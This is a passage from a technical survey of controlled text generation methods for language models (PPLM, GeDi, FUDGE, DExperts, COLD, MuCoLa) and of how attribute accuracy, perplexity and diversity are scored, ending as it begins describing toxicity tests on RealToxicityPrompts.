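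The same tests support the point about related words. *FUDGE* took words close in meaning to those on the lists and counted how many different ones appeared in each text. PPLM averaged 0.48, unsteered GPT-2 0.22 and keyword weighting 0.14. Keyword weighting's low score may partly reflect repetition, since a text that keeps using the same listed words has less room for others.

### Any classifier on any model

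Madotto and colleagues compared the language model to a woolly mammoth and the attribute model to a mouse on its back that tells it where to go. The language model is about 100,000 times larger. They promised that people who could not afford to train a large language model could steer an existing one with any attribute model they liked. They reasoned that recognising positive or political text is easier than writing it, so a small model that can recognise such text should be enough to make a large one write it. Users could also combine several attribute models, for example those for winter, politics, cooking and positive sentiment, though the texts then became less coherent.

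PPLM needs an attribute model that is differentiable, meaning that gradients can be computed through it. It also needs access to the inside of the language model, which OpenAI's service for GPT-3 did not give. *Decoding-Time Debiasing via Process Reward Models* (2026) still describes PPLM as effective but dependent on full access and a backward pass at every step. PPLM took a few hours to generate the 420 topic texts on the hardware used for *FUDGE*. The general idea has survived in chat models. *Self-Control of LLM Behaviors by Compressing Suffix Gradient into Prefix Controller* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) steers with the gradient of the model's own evaluation of its behaviour.

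The phrase "any classifier" was also too broad. PPLM's small classifier reads the internal vectors of one particular language model, so a different model needs a newly trained classifier, and the attribute has to be easy to detect in those vectors. *FUDGE* tested PPLM on completing 154 of Shakespeare's couplets with the right metre and rhyme, and PPLM failed every time. The classifiers for metre and rhyme were very poor, perhaps because this information is hard to extract from GPT-2's last layer. PPLM also failed to make the output of a Spanish–English translation model more formal. The average formality score was 0.40, compared with 0.41 without steering.

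Even with word lists, the method needed careful tuning. An ICLR Blog Track post reran the opening "The potato" with the military list and the published settings, and only one of three texts contained a military word. After tuning, all three did, but without any real connection to potatoes. In a trial of 400 combinations of settings, those that improved fluency tended to make the text more repetitive.

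The same researchers then tried to generate text about machine learning. Giving PPLM a list of 50 technical terms and no opening text produced vaguely technical passages on other subjects. When they dropped the list and gave GPT-2 the opening "The model is trained on the Iris dataset", it continued with text about machine learning. For this narrow topic, one well-chosen sentence steered GPT-2 better than PPLM's word list, though they judged only a handful of examples, by eye.

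## Reweighting next-token probabilities (2020 to 2021)

PPLM was slow and needed access to the model's internals. Three methods from 2020 and 2021, GeDi, FUDGE and DExperts, avoid both problems. They run the language model as usual, multiply its probability for each next token by a factor, and sample a token from the result. Weighted decoding did this too, but it gave a listed word the same factor regardless of context. The three newer methods use a second, usually smaller network to recalculate the factors at every step from the text so far.

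### GeDi: one small model under two codes

Steering token by token requires p(a | x₁ … xₜ) for every candidate xₜ. An ordinary classifier scores one text at a time, so it would have to run 50,257 times to cover GPT-2's vocabulary at a single position. Krause and colleagues avoided this by using a language model as the classifier. A single pass gives a probability for every possible next token, and Bayes' rule can turn these into class probabilities, as in CTRL's source attribution.

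GeDi, short for "generative discriminator", is a small model trained with control codes, for example on reviews labelled as positive or negative. At each step, the program runs it twice on the text so far, once under the code for the desired attribute, c, and once under the code for its opposite, c̄. If both codes are equally likely beforehand, the probability that a text with xₜ as its latest token has the attribute is

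p(c | x₁ … xₜ) = p(x₁ … xₜ | c) / [ p(x₁ … xₜ | c) + p(x₁ … xₜ | c̄) ]

and the large model's probabilities change to

p′(xₜ) ∝ p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁) · p(c | x₁ … xₜ)^ω

where ω sets the strength of the control.

Suppose the large model gives "awful" a probability of 0.5, "nice" 0.3 and "red" 0.2, and the text so far fits both codes equally well. In the small model, "nice" is three times as probable under the positive code as under the negative one, "awful" is a third as probable, and "red" is equally probable. The formula then gives "nice" a 0.75 probability of being positive, "awful" 0.25 and "red" 0.5. With ω = 1, the new next-token probabilities are about 0.28 for "awful", 0.5 for "nice" and about 0.22 for "red". With ω = 2, "nice" rises to 0.675.

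Over a long text, small differences between the codes multiply until the formula gives nearly every token a probability close to 0 or 1. Krause and colleagues therefore weaken each token's contribution as the text gets longer, and use a large ω to strengthen control. *DExperts* lists the recommended ω as 30. GeDi also removes the tokens that score worst on the attribute before sampling. *FUDGE* credits GeDi with strong results but criticises its reliance on several such heuristics.

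### How the contrast cancels the domain

Krause and colleagues tried the seemingly simpler method of letting the small model write the text itself, since it already has a code for positive sentiment. With models trained on film reviews, between 55 and 65 percent of the texts drifted into film reviews.

Comparing the two codes removes most of what they have in common. Suppose that after the opening of a novel, the large model gives "movie" a probability of 0.1 percent. The small model, trained on film reviews, gives it 5 percent under either code, so text drawn directly from the small model would be fifty times as likely to continue with "movie". In GeDi's formula, the 5 percent appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so "movie" gets a factor of 1/2, the same as any other neutral word. Only words that are more common in one kind of review than in the other gain or lose probability.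 In human evaluations, guides trained on film reviews controlled the tone of book text in this way. The cancellation can't be complete, because some words typical of favourable film reviews in particular would still get a boost.

The contrast also made GeDi's control codes more flexible than CTRL's. Although GeDi was trained on only four topics, it could steer a large model towards other topics when the user gave a keyword.

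The extra computation is small because the guide is much smaller than the model it steers. GPT2-XL, the largest GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters, took 0.060 seconds per token alone and 0.095 seconds with GeDi. PPLM took 3.116 seconds, about 33 times as long as GeDi.

### FUDGE: predicting how an unfinished text will end

Kevin Yang and Dan Klein's FUDGE ("Future Discriminators for Generation") trains a classifier to estimate p(a | x₁ … xₜ) directly. If B is the output of this classifier, the new probabilities are

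p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁, a) ∝ p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁) · B(x₁ … xₜ)

This is Bayes' rule for the next token with B in place of the exact probability. Yang and Klein train the classifier on every prefix of each labelled text, and give each prefix the label of the whole text. A formal sentence of 20 tokens becomes 20 training examples, all labelled "formal", including one that is a single token.

The label is only weakly related to such short pieces, but the method works because training on them teaches the classifier an average over the ways a text can continue, without adding up all 10⁹⁴ continuations. For example, if 60 percent of the training texts that begin with "I would" are formal, the best prediction for "I would" is 0.6. The average is only right for texts like those in the training data, so for two of their three tasks, Yang and Klein trained the classifier on text that GPT-2 itself had generated.

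Unlike GeDi, B has to score every candidate token separately. Yang and Klein reduced the computation by using small recurrent networks and scoring only the language model's 200 most probable tokens. They generated the 420 topic texts in at most 15 minutes, compared with a few hours for PPLM. At 80 tokens per text, this is less than 0.03 seconds per token, though their GPT-2 was smaller than the one in the GeDi test.

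Given the first line of a Shakespeare couplet, the program had to write a ten-syllable second line in the right metre that rhymed with the first and ended the sentence. Yang and Klein trained separate predictors for metre, rhyme and sentence ending, and added the logarithms of their outputs to GPT-2's logits. A rule-based checker accepted 44 percent of the resulting lines, compared with 21 percent from a GPT-2 they had fine-tuned with labels for the same three properties, and none from the original GPT-2 or PPLM. The training data contained almost no correct couplets, so the predictors must have learned the properties separately. Shakespeare's own lines passed only 45 percent of the time, because the checker rejects loose rhymes and words missing from a modern pronouncing dictionary.

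One of the couplets shows the effect of predicting the ending. The first line ended in "I fear", and FUDGE continued with "for this shall be the end. That's pretty clear." After "That's", the line had seven syllables, so "clear" would have rhymed but ended the line two syllables early, and "pretty" filled the gap. The constraints reduced fluency, raising average perplexity from 44.3 for plain GPT-2 to 70.9.

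**Topics.** Yang and Klein reused PPLM's seven topics, word lists and 20 openings. Their predictor estimates whether a word will appear later in the text, so it can favour a token that leads towards a topic word. In a text about space, for example, FUDGE wrote about "a mysterious ship" that would land on Earth. The word list included "Earth" but not "ship". Human judges found 74 percent of FUDGE's texts on topic, compared with 45 percent of PPLM's, and rated FUDGE's fluency slightly higher (4.16 compared with 4.05).

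The difference was smaller for words related to those on the lists, where FUDGE averaged 0.59 per text and PPLM 0.48. Doubling FUDGE's control strength raised its average to 0.76 but also raised perplexity from 40.7 to 56.5.

**Formality in translation.** FUDGE was also used to make a model's English translations of informal Spanish telephone conversations more formal. A classifier's average probability that the translations were formal rose from 0.41 without FUDGE to 0.48 with it. BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with reference translations, barely changed, from 22.03 to 22.18. Yang and Klein also tried having a separate model rewrite the translations formally, which raised formality to 0.97 but cut BLEU to 9.63 because the rewriting often changed the meaning.

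FUDGE's changes were often minor, such as adding a capital letter and a full stop. A larger change turned "Ah, in my, in England, for example." into "Ah, in England, for example." FUDGE can only choose among continuations that are already plausible under the translation model, which limits how formal the text can become but also helps preserve the meaning.

### DExperts: adding and subtracting logits

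Alisa Liu and colleagues simplified the calculation further in DExperts ("Decoding-time Experts"). They take two copies of GPT-2 and train one, the expert, on text with the attribute and the other, the anti-expert, on text with the opposite attribute. All three models read the same text so far. If their logits for the next token are z for the base model, z⁺ for the expert and z⁻ for the anti-expert, the new probabilities are

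p′ = softmax( z + α(z⁺ − z⁻) )

Adding logits corresponds to multiplying probabilities, so the formula can also take the form

p′(xₜ) ∝ p(xₜ) · ( p⁺(xₜ) / p⁻(xₜ) )^α

where every probability depends on the text so far.

The earlier example works here too. The base model gives "awful" 0.5, "nice" 0.3 and "red" 0.2, and the ratios of expert to anti-expert are 1/3, 3 and 1. With α = 1:

| Token | Base probability | Expert / anti-expert | Product | New probability |
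|---|---|---|---|---|
| awful | 0.5 | 1/3 | 0.167 | 0.13 |
| nice | 0.3 | 3 | 0.900 | 0.71 |
| red | 0.2 | 1 | 0.200 | 0.16 |

The products add up to 1.267, and dividing each by this sum gives the last column. The "red" token loses some probability, even though neither model disfavors it, because "nice" has gained so much. At α = 3.2, the value Liu and colleagues used for sentiment, "nice" would reach about 98 percent. Reweighting changes the probabilities much less when the base model has already put nearly all of its probability on one token.

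At its basic strength, GeDi gave "nice" a probability of only 50 percent, although the ratios were the same. Its factor is a probability and can't exceed 1, whereas a ratio has no upper limit. GeDi's factor also depends on the whole text, so once a text is clearly positive, most tokens get similar factors and the steering weakens. DExperts uses only the next token's ratio, so its steering doesn't weaken in this way. Liu and colleagues conclude from their experiments that directly combining the models' probabilities steers text more effectively than using them to estimate a class's probability.

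Reweighting by an unlimited probability ratio is risky for rare tokens. If the expert gives a nonsensical token a probability of one in ten million and the anti-expert gives it one in a billion, the ratio is 100, though both numbers are little more than noise. Liu and colleagues therefore apply nucleus sampling to the base model first and reweight only the tokens that remain, so the experts can't bring back a token that this step excluded.

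The experts take little data or time to train. For sentiment, Liu and colleagues used about 5,000 positive and 4,650 negative film reviews, and the smallest experts took about half a minute each on one graphics card. On neutral prompts, these 124-million-parameter experts steered a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 as well as experts of its own size did, but they were weaker when the prompt favoured the opposite sentiment. The method needs only the base model's output probabilities, so Liu and colleagues could apply it to a small version of GPT-3 through OpenAI's service, which returned the 100 most probable tokens at each step.

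### Sentiment, with and against the prompt

Liu and colleagues tested sentiment control on the same prompts from web pages that had shown the weakness of CTRL's rating codes. The figures below are for positive steering, with 25 continuations per prompt.

| Method | Positive, neutral prompts | Positive, negative prompts | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50.02% | 0.00% | 29.28 |
| PPLM | 52.68% | 8.72% | 142.11 |
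| GPT-2 trained further on positive web pages | 77.24% | 14.17% | 30.52 |
| GeDi | 86.01% | 26.80% | 58.41 |
| DExperts | 94.46% | 36.42% | 45.83 |
| Positive expert alone | 79.83% | 43.80% | 64.32 |
| DExperts without the expert | 60.72% | 4.43% | 46.00 |

DExperts made nearly all continuations of neutral prompts positive, but failed to do so for almost two thirds of continuations of negative prompts. It can only promote tokens that are already plausible under the base model, and few of these are positive after a negative prompt.

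The positive expert did better on negative prompts when it wrote the text alone, but Liu and colleagues found that it tended to steer everything towards films, which its higher perplexity reflects. When the base model replaced the expert, leaving only the anti-expert specialised, hardly any continuations of negative prompts were positive, so steering away from negative text is evidently not the same as steering towards positive text.

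DExperts turned positive prompts negative more often than it turned negative prompts positive. On prompts that GPT-2 almost always continued positively, it produced negative text 64 percent of the time. Liu and colleagues suggest that a positive text is easier to turn negative than the reverse, but they add that readers may find the sudden change unexpected. When steered toward negative sentiment, DExperts continued the opening "Trust in automation can only evolve from" with "bad thinking: automation will fail because its logic is incoherent and artificial".

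The classifier that produced these percentages was trained on the same collection of film reviews as the experts, which could have favoured DExperts. Kumar, Paria and Tsvetkov (2022), in *Gradient-Based Constrained Sampling from Language Models*, checked this with three classifiers on PPLM's 15 sentiment prompts. A film-review classifier labelled 91.2 percent of DExperts' texts positive, one trained on Yelp reviews, mostly of local businesses, labelled 83.4 percent positive, and one trained on 15 data sets labelled 95.4 percent positive. These results indicate that DExperts did control sentiment, even if the film-review figure is somewhat high.

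The other two methods, GeDi and FUDGE, did worse in the same test. GeDi reached 99.0 percent with the film-review classifier, but its perplexity rose to 268.7, compared with 38.6 for plain GPT-2, and a grammar classifier accepted only 54 percent of its texts. FUDGE reached only 67.6 percent, perhaps because it normally gives its predictor no extra weight. Its perplexity was 10.3, but Kumar and colleagues warn that a value this low usually means repetitive text. However, they were proposing a competing method and tested only a few prompts, and GeDi's perplexity was far lower in Liu and colleagues' larger test.

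Human judges supported the main result. When they compared pairs of continuations meant to turn a positive prompt negative, they preferred DExperts to GPT-2, CTRL, PPLM and further-trained GPT-2 between 62 and 78 percent of the time. GeDi came close to DExperts in sentiment, but judges rated its continuations much worse for fluency and for following from the prompt.

Liu and colleagues also tried to change the sentiment of existing sentences, using a base model that reproduces its input. "Great food but horrible staff and very very rude workers!" became "A very nice restaurant". The result is positive and fluent but omits the complaint and nearly everything else. Only the base model receives the original sentence. The experts condition on just the output so far, so their predictions cannot reflect which content should be kept.

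### What the extra models cost

DExperts runs three models for each token, using only forward passes. For a 20-token continuation, Liu and colleagues measured 0.094 seconds for GPT-2, 0.186 to 0.334 for DExperts (depending on the size of the experts), 0.276 for GeDi and 25.39 for PPLM. GeDi's overhead was larger here than in Krause and colleagues' test, partly because the base model was half as big, so the guide's two passes made up more of the work. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar, 2026) reports that DExperts slowed generation tenfold, from 0.2 to 2.0 seconds per text. The three models in that test were all the same size, which should roughly triple the work, so much of the slowdown probably comes from the implementation.

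### Alternatives from the same years

Prefix tuning (2021) trains a short series of vectors that go in front of the prompt and leaves the model's weights unchanged, so each attribute needs training but generation takes little extra computation. Energy-based sampling revises a whole text at once. *COLD Decoding* (Qin, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) scores a text for fluency and for each constraint fᵢ, and aims to sample from p(x) ∝ exp(Σᵢ λᵢ fᵢ(x)). COLD starts with a mixture of possible tokens at each position, adjusts all positions together using gradients and random noise, and then picks one likely token for each. It can therefore use later words, for example to fill the gap in "The ___ has eight legs". Kumar and colleagues' version, MuCoLa, adjusts one vector per position and lets the user set a threshold for each constraint. With two sentiment classifiers as constraints, it made 93.7 percent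 of texts positive at a perplexity of 28.9. But it was 15 to 20 times slower than writing from left to right, and the user had to fix the length of the text in advance. After each update, MuCoLa also replaces every vector with that of the nearest real token, and *Structured Voronoi Sampling* (2023) points out that the procedure then no longer samples from the intended distribution. *Principled Gradient-based Markov Chain Monte Carlo for Text Generation* (2023) raises a similar objection to COLD, whose distribution over mixtures of tokens may have little to do with the distribution over actual texts.

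## How attribute accuracy and fluency were scored

By 2021, researchers had settled on a common way to test control methods. They gave a method short prompts and one fixed attribute, sampled many continuations, and used a classifier to count those with the attribute. They estimated fluency from the continuations' perplexity under a second language model and measured diversity by counting different word sequences. Human judges saw only a small sample of the texts.

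### A typical test and its formulas

*DExperts* tested sentiment control on prompts made from half-sentences from web pages, each 4 to 10 tokens long. GPT-2 generated 25 continuations for each of 100,000 prompts, and a classifier labelled every continuation positive or negative. A prompt counted as neutral if 12 or 13 of its continuations were positive. Most methods then generated 25 continuations of at most 20 tokens for each of 5,000 neutral prompts. PPLM, by far the slowest, continued only 500 of them.

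GPT-2's score of 50 percent on neutral prompts therefore results from how the prompts were selected. A prompt can get 12 or 13 positive labels because its continuations express strong feelings in both directions, or because they express no feeling and the labels are close to random.

The selection also affects the negative prompts, for which all 25 of GPT-2's continuations were negative. GPT-2 scores zero on them, almost certainly because its score comes from the same continuations used to select the prompts. A prompt that GPT-2 continues positively 5 percent of the time still has a 28 percent chance of getting 25 negative continuations. Fresh samples would probably have scored a little above zero, so small gains on these prompts, such as the 4 percent for DExperts without its expert, may partly come from drawing new samples.

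**Attribute accuracy** is the share of continuations with the desired label, averaged over the P prompts:

accuracy = (1/P) Σₚ (continuations of prompt p with the attribute / all continuations of prompt p)

If three prompts have 20, 15 and 10 positive continuations out of 25, the shares are 80, 60 and 40 percent and the accuracy is 60 percent.

**Perplexity** depends on the probability that the scoring model gives each of the n tokens in a text:

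perplexity = exp( −(1/n) Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) )

If four tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.2, the perplexity is about 4.5. If the last probability is 0.02 instead, the perplexity rises to about 8.0, so one unlikely token can nearly double the perplexity of a short text.

**Distinct-n** is the number of different n-word sequences in a text, divided by either the total number of n-word sequences or the number of words. "The sauce was great and the sauce was fresh" has eight pairs of neighbouring words, six of them different, so its distinct-2 is 0.75 by the first definition and 0.67 by the second, which divides by its nine words.

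These numbers are hard to compare between papers. Liu and colleagues calculated distinct-n over the 25 continuations of one prompt, whereas Dathathri and colleagues pooled all the texts for an attribute. Common words recur more often in a larger pool, which may be why GPT-2's distinct-1 is 0.58 in Liu's paper and 0.37 in Dathathri's. Dathathri and colleagues also measured perplexity with the original GPT of 2018, while Liu and colleagues used the largest GPT-2. That model may give typical GPT-2 text a lower perplexity because it was trained on the same web pages as the model they were steering.

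A few extreme texts can also distort mean perplexity. If 24 texts have a perplexity of 30 and one has 3,000, the mean is about 149. Liu and colleagues attribute PPLM's mean of 142 in the *DExperts* test to occasional texts with extremely high perplexity. Most of PPLM's texts were probably normal and a few were broken, but the mean alone might suggest that all of them were somewhat clumsy.

For the human study, Liu and colleagues used 30 prompts of each kind and showed crowd workers two continuations at a time. Three workers judged each pair, choosing which continuation better fitted the target sentiment, which was more fluent and which followed better from the prompt. They could also rate the two as equal. The question about the prompt matters because none of the three automatic scores measures relevance to it directly. But preferring one continuation over another doesn't show that either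 has the target sentiment.

### A method is a curve

Stronger control, through a higher α in DExperts or a larger step size in PPLM, usually raises both attribute accuracy and perplexity. Each method's results therefore form a curve, and a table normally shows only one point on it. Liu and colleagues plotted this curve for DExperts for α from −3.4 to 3.4. They chose 3.2 for their main test because gains in sentiment control above that value came with larger losses in fluency.

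Comparing two methods at one setting each often doesn't show which is better. On neutral prompts, GPT-2 trained further on positive web pages produced positive text 77 percent of the time at a perplexity of 30.5. DExperts did so 94 percent of the time, but at a worse perplexity of 45.8. A fair comparison would lower α, the steering strength, until DExperts also reached 77 percent, and then compare the perplexities.

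A comparison can also use poor settings for one of the methods. Liu and colleagues searched for PPLM's best step size and number of updates on 20 prompts from their toxicity test. PPLM was too slow for them to repeat the search for sentiment, so they reused those settings. PPLM's 53 percent on neutral prompts is therefore weak evidence of what it could have achieved with better settings.

Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (2026) used a more careful procedure in *Steering Without Breaking*. They steered diffusion language models, which fill in all positions of a text over many steps instead of writing from left to right. For each method, they generated 200 texts at each of 20 steering strengths. Among the strengths that met minimum quality standards, they reported the one that produced the attribute most strongly.

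Even this rule can favour the method that damages the text more. On LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter model, classifier confidence was 95.0 percent with equal steering at every step and 84.8 percent with steering mainly at the steps where the attribute was forming. But when Zhou and colleagues compared the two methods at equal confidence across four models, the second produced better text in 82 percent of the comparisons.

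### What people and a classifier found in the same texts

PPLM's sentiment test lets us check classifier scores directly against human judgments, because Dathathri and colleagues collected both. They used 15 openings and two target sentiments, and generated three texts per combination for most methods. As in the topic test, "with ranking" means keeping only the best-scoring drafts. The table also includes a version of GPT-2 that OpenAI researchers had tuned by reinforcement learning, rewarding text that people found positive.

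| Method | Intended sentiment, people | Intended sentiment, classifier | Perplexity | Fluency, people (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 19.3% | 52.2% | 42.1 | 3.54 |
| GPT-2 with ranking | 41.5% | 62.2% | 44.6 | 3.65 |
| PPLM steering | 39.6% | 64.4% | 41.8 | 2.79 |
| PPLM steering with ranking | 73.7% | 78.8% | 46.6 | 3.29 |
| CTRL | 76.7% | 96.6% | 37.4 | 3.54 |
| GPT-2 tuned by reinforcement learning | 13.3% | 77.8% | 217.3 | 3.31 |
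| Weighted decoding | 18.9% | 52.2% | 31.7 | 3.67 |

The classifier labeled 52.2 percent of plain GPT-2's texts with the intended sentiment, while human annotators found that sentiment in 19.3 percent. Most of this gap comes from the answers each could give. The classifier had to label every text positive or negative, even a passage about potatoes and cauliflower being in season. The annotators compared two texts and could answer "both" or "neither".

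With two labels and two equally common targets, an unsteered model will score about 50 percent however the classifier labels its texts. If the classifier labels a share q of them positive, the model scores q when the target is positive and 1 − q when it is negative, which averages to one half. People, by contrast, found 3.7 percent of GPT-2's texts positive and 34.8 percent negative, which leaves about 60 percent with no clear sentiment.

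The two-label scale also makes improvements look smaller. PPLM with ranking gained 54 points over GPT-2 when people judged the texts, but 27 when the classifier did. When steering turns a text with no sentiment into one with the target sentiment, the human count rises by one. The classifier's count rises by only half on average, because the classifier had already given about half of these texts the target label.

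The classifier rated the model tuned by reinforcement learning nearly as high as PPLM with ranking, but human judges rated it below plain GPT-2. The human score is uncertain, because the paper's main table gives 13.3 percent while its breakdown by sentiment gives 26.7 percent, exactly twice as much. The lower number may be an average over two sentiments, although this model was tested on only one. Even 26.7 percent is 51 points below the classifier's 77.8 percent. An unsteered model scores 50 percent when both sentiments are tested equally, but this model was tested only on positive sentiment, so any tendency of the classifier to label unclear text positive would raise its score.

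CTRL scored well on both measures, although the 96.6 percent it got from the classifier may be too high. The classifier was trained on film reviews, and when given its rating codes, CTRL tends to write reviews, the kind of text such a classifier handles best.

The human figures have a weakness too, because they depend on the other text in the pair. PPLM with ranking scored 73.7 percent in comparisons with its own variants and GPT-2, but 61.1 percent in comparisons with weighted decoding. Annotators may also have judged plain GPT-2 harshly because they always saw it next to a ranked or steered text. So 19.3 percent is probably not the exact share of GPT-2 texts that readers would find suitably positive or negative if they read them alone.

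### Scoring with the classifier that steers

A method steered by the same classifier that scores it can exploit that classifier's mistakes. Suppose a classifier wrongly labels one neutral text in ten as positive, and a program writes ten neutral drafts and keeps the one this classifier rates as most positive. The chance that at least one draft gets the wrong label is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65 percent. Scoring with the same classifier would therefore give an accuracy of 65 percent, even though none of the texts is positive. Scoring with a different classifier that has the same error rate but unrelated errors would give 10 percent.

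Researchers usually scored with a different classifier from the one they steered with. This reduces the problem, but two classifiers trained on the same data may share some of their errors. If positive film reviews often mention a particular director, both may learn to treat the name as praise. Dathathri and colleagues trained their two classifiers on separate data sets, though both sets consisted of film reviews.

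The scoring classifier in *DExperts* was trained on the same film reviews as the experts. Liu and colleagues also used it to select the prompts and the 2 percent of web pages on which they further trained a GPT-2 baseline, so that baseline may also have benefited from the classifier's errors. A side experiment suggests that shared data did not matter much. When they retrained GeDi on the experts' data set, its sentiment control became 1 to 2 percent worse, whereas a large advantage from shared data should have improved it.

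Bing and Shao (2026), in *The Illusion of Control*, show how wrong a steering classifier can be. Their generator writes reviews from a code, a list of numbers representing the desired attributes, and small classifiers can predict the attributes from the code. One way to choose a code is to search for the one these classifiers rate highest. The search found codes that they rated highly, but these were far from any the generator had been trained on.

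The resulting texts were repetitive or off topic. One text, meant to be a negative review of a bar, consisted mostly of the words "class" and "kids". Outside classifiers checked the texts for four attributes. Average accuracy on four models ranged from 41.5 to 46.9 percent, compared with 42.5 percent for random guessing. The method tested was a stripped-down version of steering with a classifier, without PPLM's safeguards for fluency, so the results don't show that PPLM fails in the same way. Adding a penalty for unusual codes raised accuracy on the smallest model from 43 to 57.5 percent.

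### What low perplexity rewards

In PPLM's sentiment test, steering GPT-2 without ranking left its perplexity almost unchanged, at 41.8 compared with 42.1, but lowered its human fluency rating from 3.54 to 2.79. The model tuned by reinforcement learning had a perplexity five times as high but a better fluency rating than the steered model, at 3.31.

Repetition is a common reason for misleadingly low perplexity. *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (2024) gives the example of a token that occurs 20 times in a row, after which a language model assigns a high probability to another repeat. Suppose the scoring model gives the first occurrence a probability of 0.02, the second 0.5 and the next 18 0.9 each. The perplexity of these 20 tokens is about 1.4, far lower than that of a normal sentence.

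Zhou and colleagues found this effect on LLaDA. With one of their steering methods, mean perplexity improved from 7.1 to 5.1, but fluency fell from 3.56 to 2.64 on a 1-to-5 scale rated by a language model. On the other three models, perplexity and rated fluency agreed well, with absolute correlations between 0.77 and 0.88. Perplexity is therefore often usable, but it can fail when strong steering makes a model repeat itself, which is one of the most important problems to detect when testing control methods.

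Good text can also have a high perplexity. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) compares several continuations, and the one with the highest perplexity is well formed but uses "carrot" unusually, to describe a sound. A repetitive text and a very simple one have the lowest perplexity. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2022) report in *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality* that short texts tend to have a higher perplexity than long ones and that punctuation can change the score considerably.

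Cedro and Martens (2026), in *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations*, compared two explanations of the same credit decision. One was connected prose, and the other was a list in which every sentence after the first followed the pattern "The second most important feature is Age". The list scored much better on perplexity, where lower is better (4.65, against 15.10 for the prose), but the prose scored better on distinct-2, where higher is better (0.92, against 0.62 for the list).

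Perplexity also depends on how a model picks tokens. In PPLM's topic test, CTRL's text had a perplexity of 24.5 and GPT-2's had 39.9, but people rated them almost equally fluent, at 3.63 and 3.60. CTRL picked the most probable token nearly every time, and another language model will usually assign a high probability to such text too.

Some researchers have replaced perplexity with the syntactic log-odds ratio (SLOR), which corrects for rare words:

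SLOR = (1/n) · ( log p(x) − log pᵤ(x) )

Here pᵤ(x) is the product of the words' overall frequencies, regardless of context. If "carrot" makes up one word in 100,000 and the model gives it a probability of one in 10,000 in this sentence, it adds log 10, or 2.3, to the sum. Perplexity would reflect only the word's low probability. *Output Composability of QLoRA PEFT Modules for Plug-and-Play Attribute-Controlled Text Generation* (2026) uses SLOR for this reason, and averages the results of three attribute classifiers. Lorandi and Belz found that SLOR and perplexity rank control systems very differently. But SLOR doesn't solve the problem of repetition. If a word has an overall frequency of one in 1,000 and the model gives it a probability of 0.9 because it has just occurred ten times, it adds log 900, or 6.8.

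Distinct-n detects repetition but, unlike perplexity, favours random text, because random words rarely form the same sequence twice. In one of Bing and Shao's experiments, distinct-2 was highest, at 0.50, for the broken texts with a perplexity of 132. When a penalty on unusual codes brought perplexity down to about 20, distinct-2 fell towards 0.30. Using both scores therefore helps, but a text that mixes repeated phrases with random words could still get moderate values on both.

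### Default labels for broken text

Even a separate classifier may not score broken text sensibly. In one test, Bing and Shao asked for reviews with one combination of attributes: negative, male, American food and present tense. With the codes from the classifier search, a LLaMA model with 1 billion parameters wrote nonsense with an average perplexity of 1,181, yet the separate classifiers still gave it an average accuracy of 64 percent. On 39 other combinations, the same models scored 41 percent.

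This happened because these classifiers tended to label nonsense "negative", "male" and "present" whatever the target, and those labels happened to match three of the four requested attributes. If the classifiers had always given these labels and never "American", the score would have been 75 percent. The sentiment and tense labels varied between training runs, which lowered the average, but "male" came up every time. Testing many different targets reveals the problem, because a fixed label that fits one target will be wrong for others.

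Two classifiers can also disagree about the same broken text. When Bing and Shao tested positive and negative business reviews with a larger model, one sentiment classifier scored the broken output at 50 percent and another at 92 percent. The broken output had a perplexity of 432, compared with 17 for text generated from a code based on a real review.

A default label of "positive", which is how Bing and Shao explain the 92 percent, can't fully account for it. A classifier that labeled every text "positive" would score only 50 percent, because it would be wrong for every negative target. This one was right for all the positive targets and 83 percent of the negative ones. Although the texts were no longer readable as reviews, they may have kept a few words that indicated the intended sentiment.

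### A language model as the judge

More recently, researchers have also used a large language model to rate the texts. Unlike a two-label classifier, it can label a text as having no clear sentiment, and it can rate fluency separately. Bing and Shao used Claude Opus 4.7 to check whether 20 texts from each method had the right sentiment, type of food and tense. Random guessing would match 1.2 of the three attributes on average. Texts from the classifier search matched 0.8, less than chance, because many expressed no attribute at all. The model rated none of the 20 as fluent. Texts from codes that a small network predicted from the requested labels matched 2.45, and the model rated all 20 as fluent.

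A judge of this kind also needs to be checked against people. Zhou and colleagues found that their judge's ratings on a five-point fluency scale agreed with the human consensus 73 percent of the time. The disagreements were mostly about texts in the middle of the scale, so the judge is better suited to rejecting broken text than to detecting small differences between methods that both produce fairly fluent text.

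## Toxicity avoidance as the main test (2020 to 2023)

From 2020, researchers often tested whether control methods could stop a language model from writing insults, threats, slurs and other toxic text. Earlier tests on sentiment and topic had mostly served to show that a method worked, but toxicity was a practical obstacle to using language models in products, because GPT-2 and GPT-3 sometimes wrote abuse after harmless prompts.

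### Prompts from ordinary web pages

Most of these tests took their prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020). Gehman and colleagues scored sentences from OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's training data, for toxicity on a scale from 0 to 1. They used Perspective API, a free online service from the Google subsidiary Jigsaw that newspapers used to moderate comments. Most web text is harmless, so they drew 25,000 sentences from each quarter of the scale to get enough toxic ones. They then cut each sentence in half and used the first half, about 12 tokens long, as the prompt.

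When they scored the halves separately, 21,744 prompts were rated toxic (a score of at least 0.5) and 77,272 nontoxic. About half of the full sentences had been rated toxic, so more than a third of the nontoxic prompts must be the openings of toxic sentences. The nontoxic part of the test is therefore harder than a random sample of web text.

Perspective defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. Its score estimates the probability that a text is toxic, not how toxic it is, so an obvious mild insult can score higher than a veiled threat. Three of the researchers checked the scores by judging 100 GPT-2 texts themselves, and they agreed with Perspective on 80 percent of them. Agreement was 88 percent on 100 human-written web documents.

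### The worst of 25 continuations

For each prompt, the model writes 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens, and Perspective scores each one without the prompt. Gehman and colleagues report two numbers:

- **Expected maximum toxicity** is the highest of the 25 scores, averaged over all prompts.
- **Toxicity probability** is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations scores 0.5 or more.

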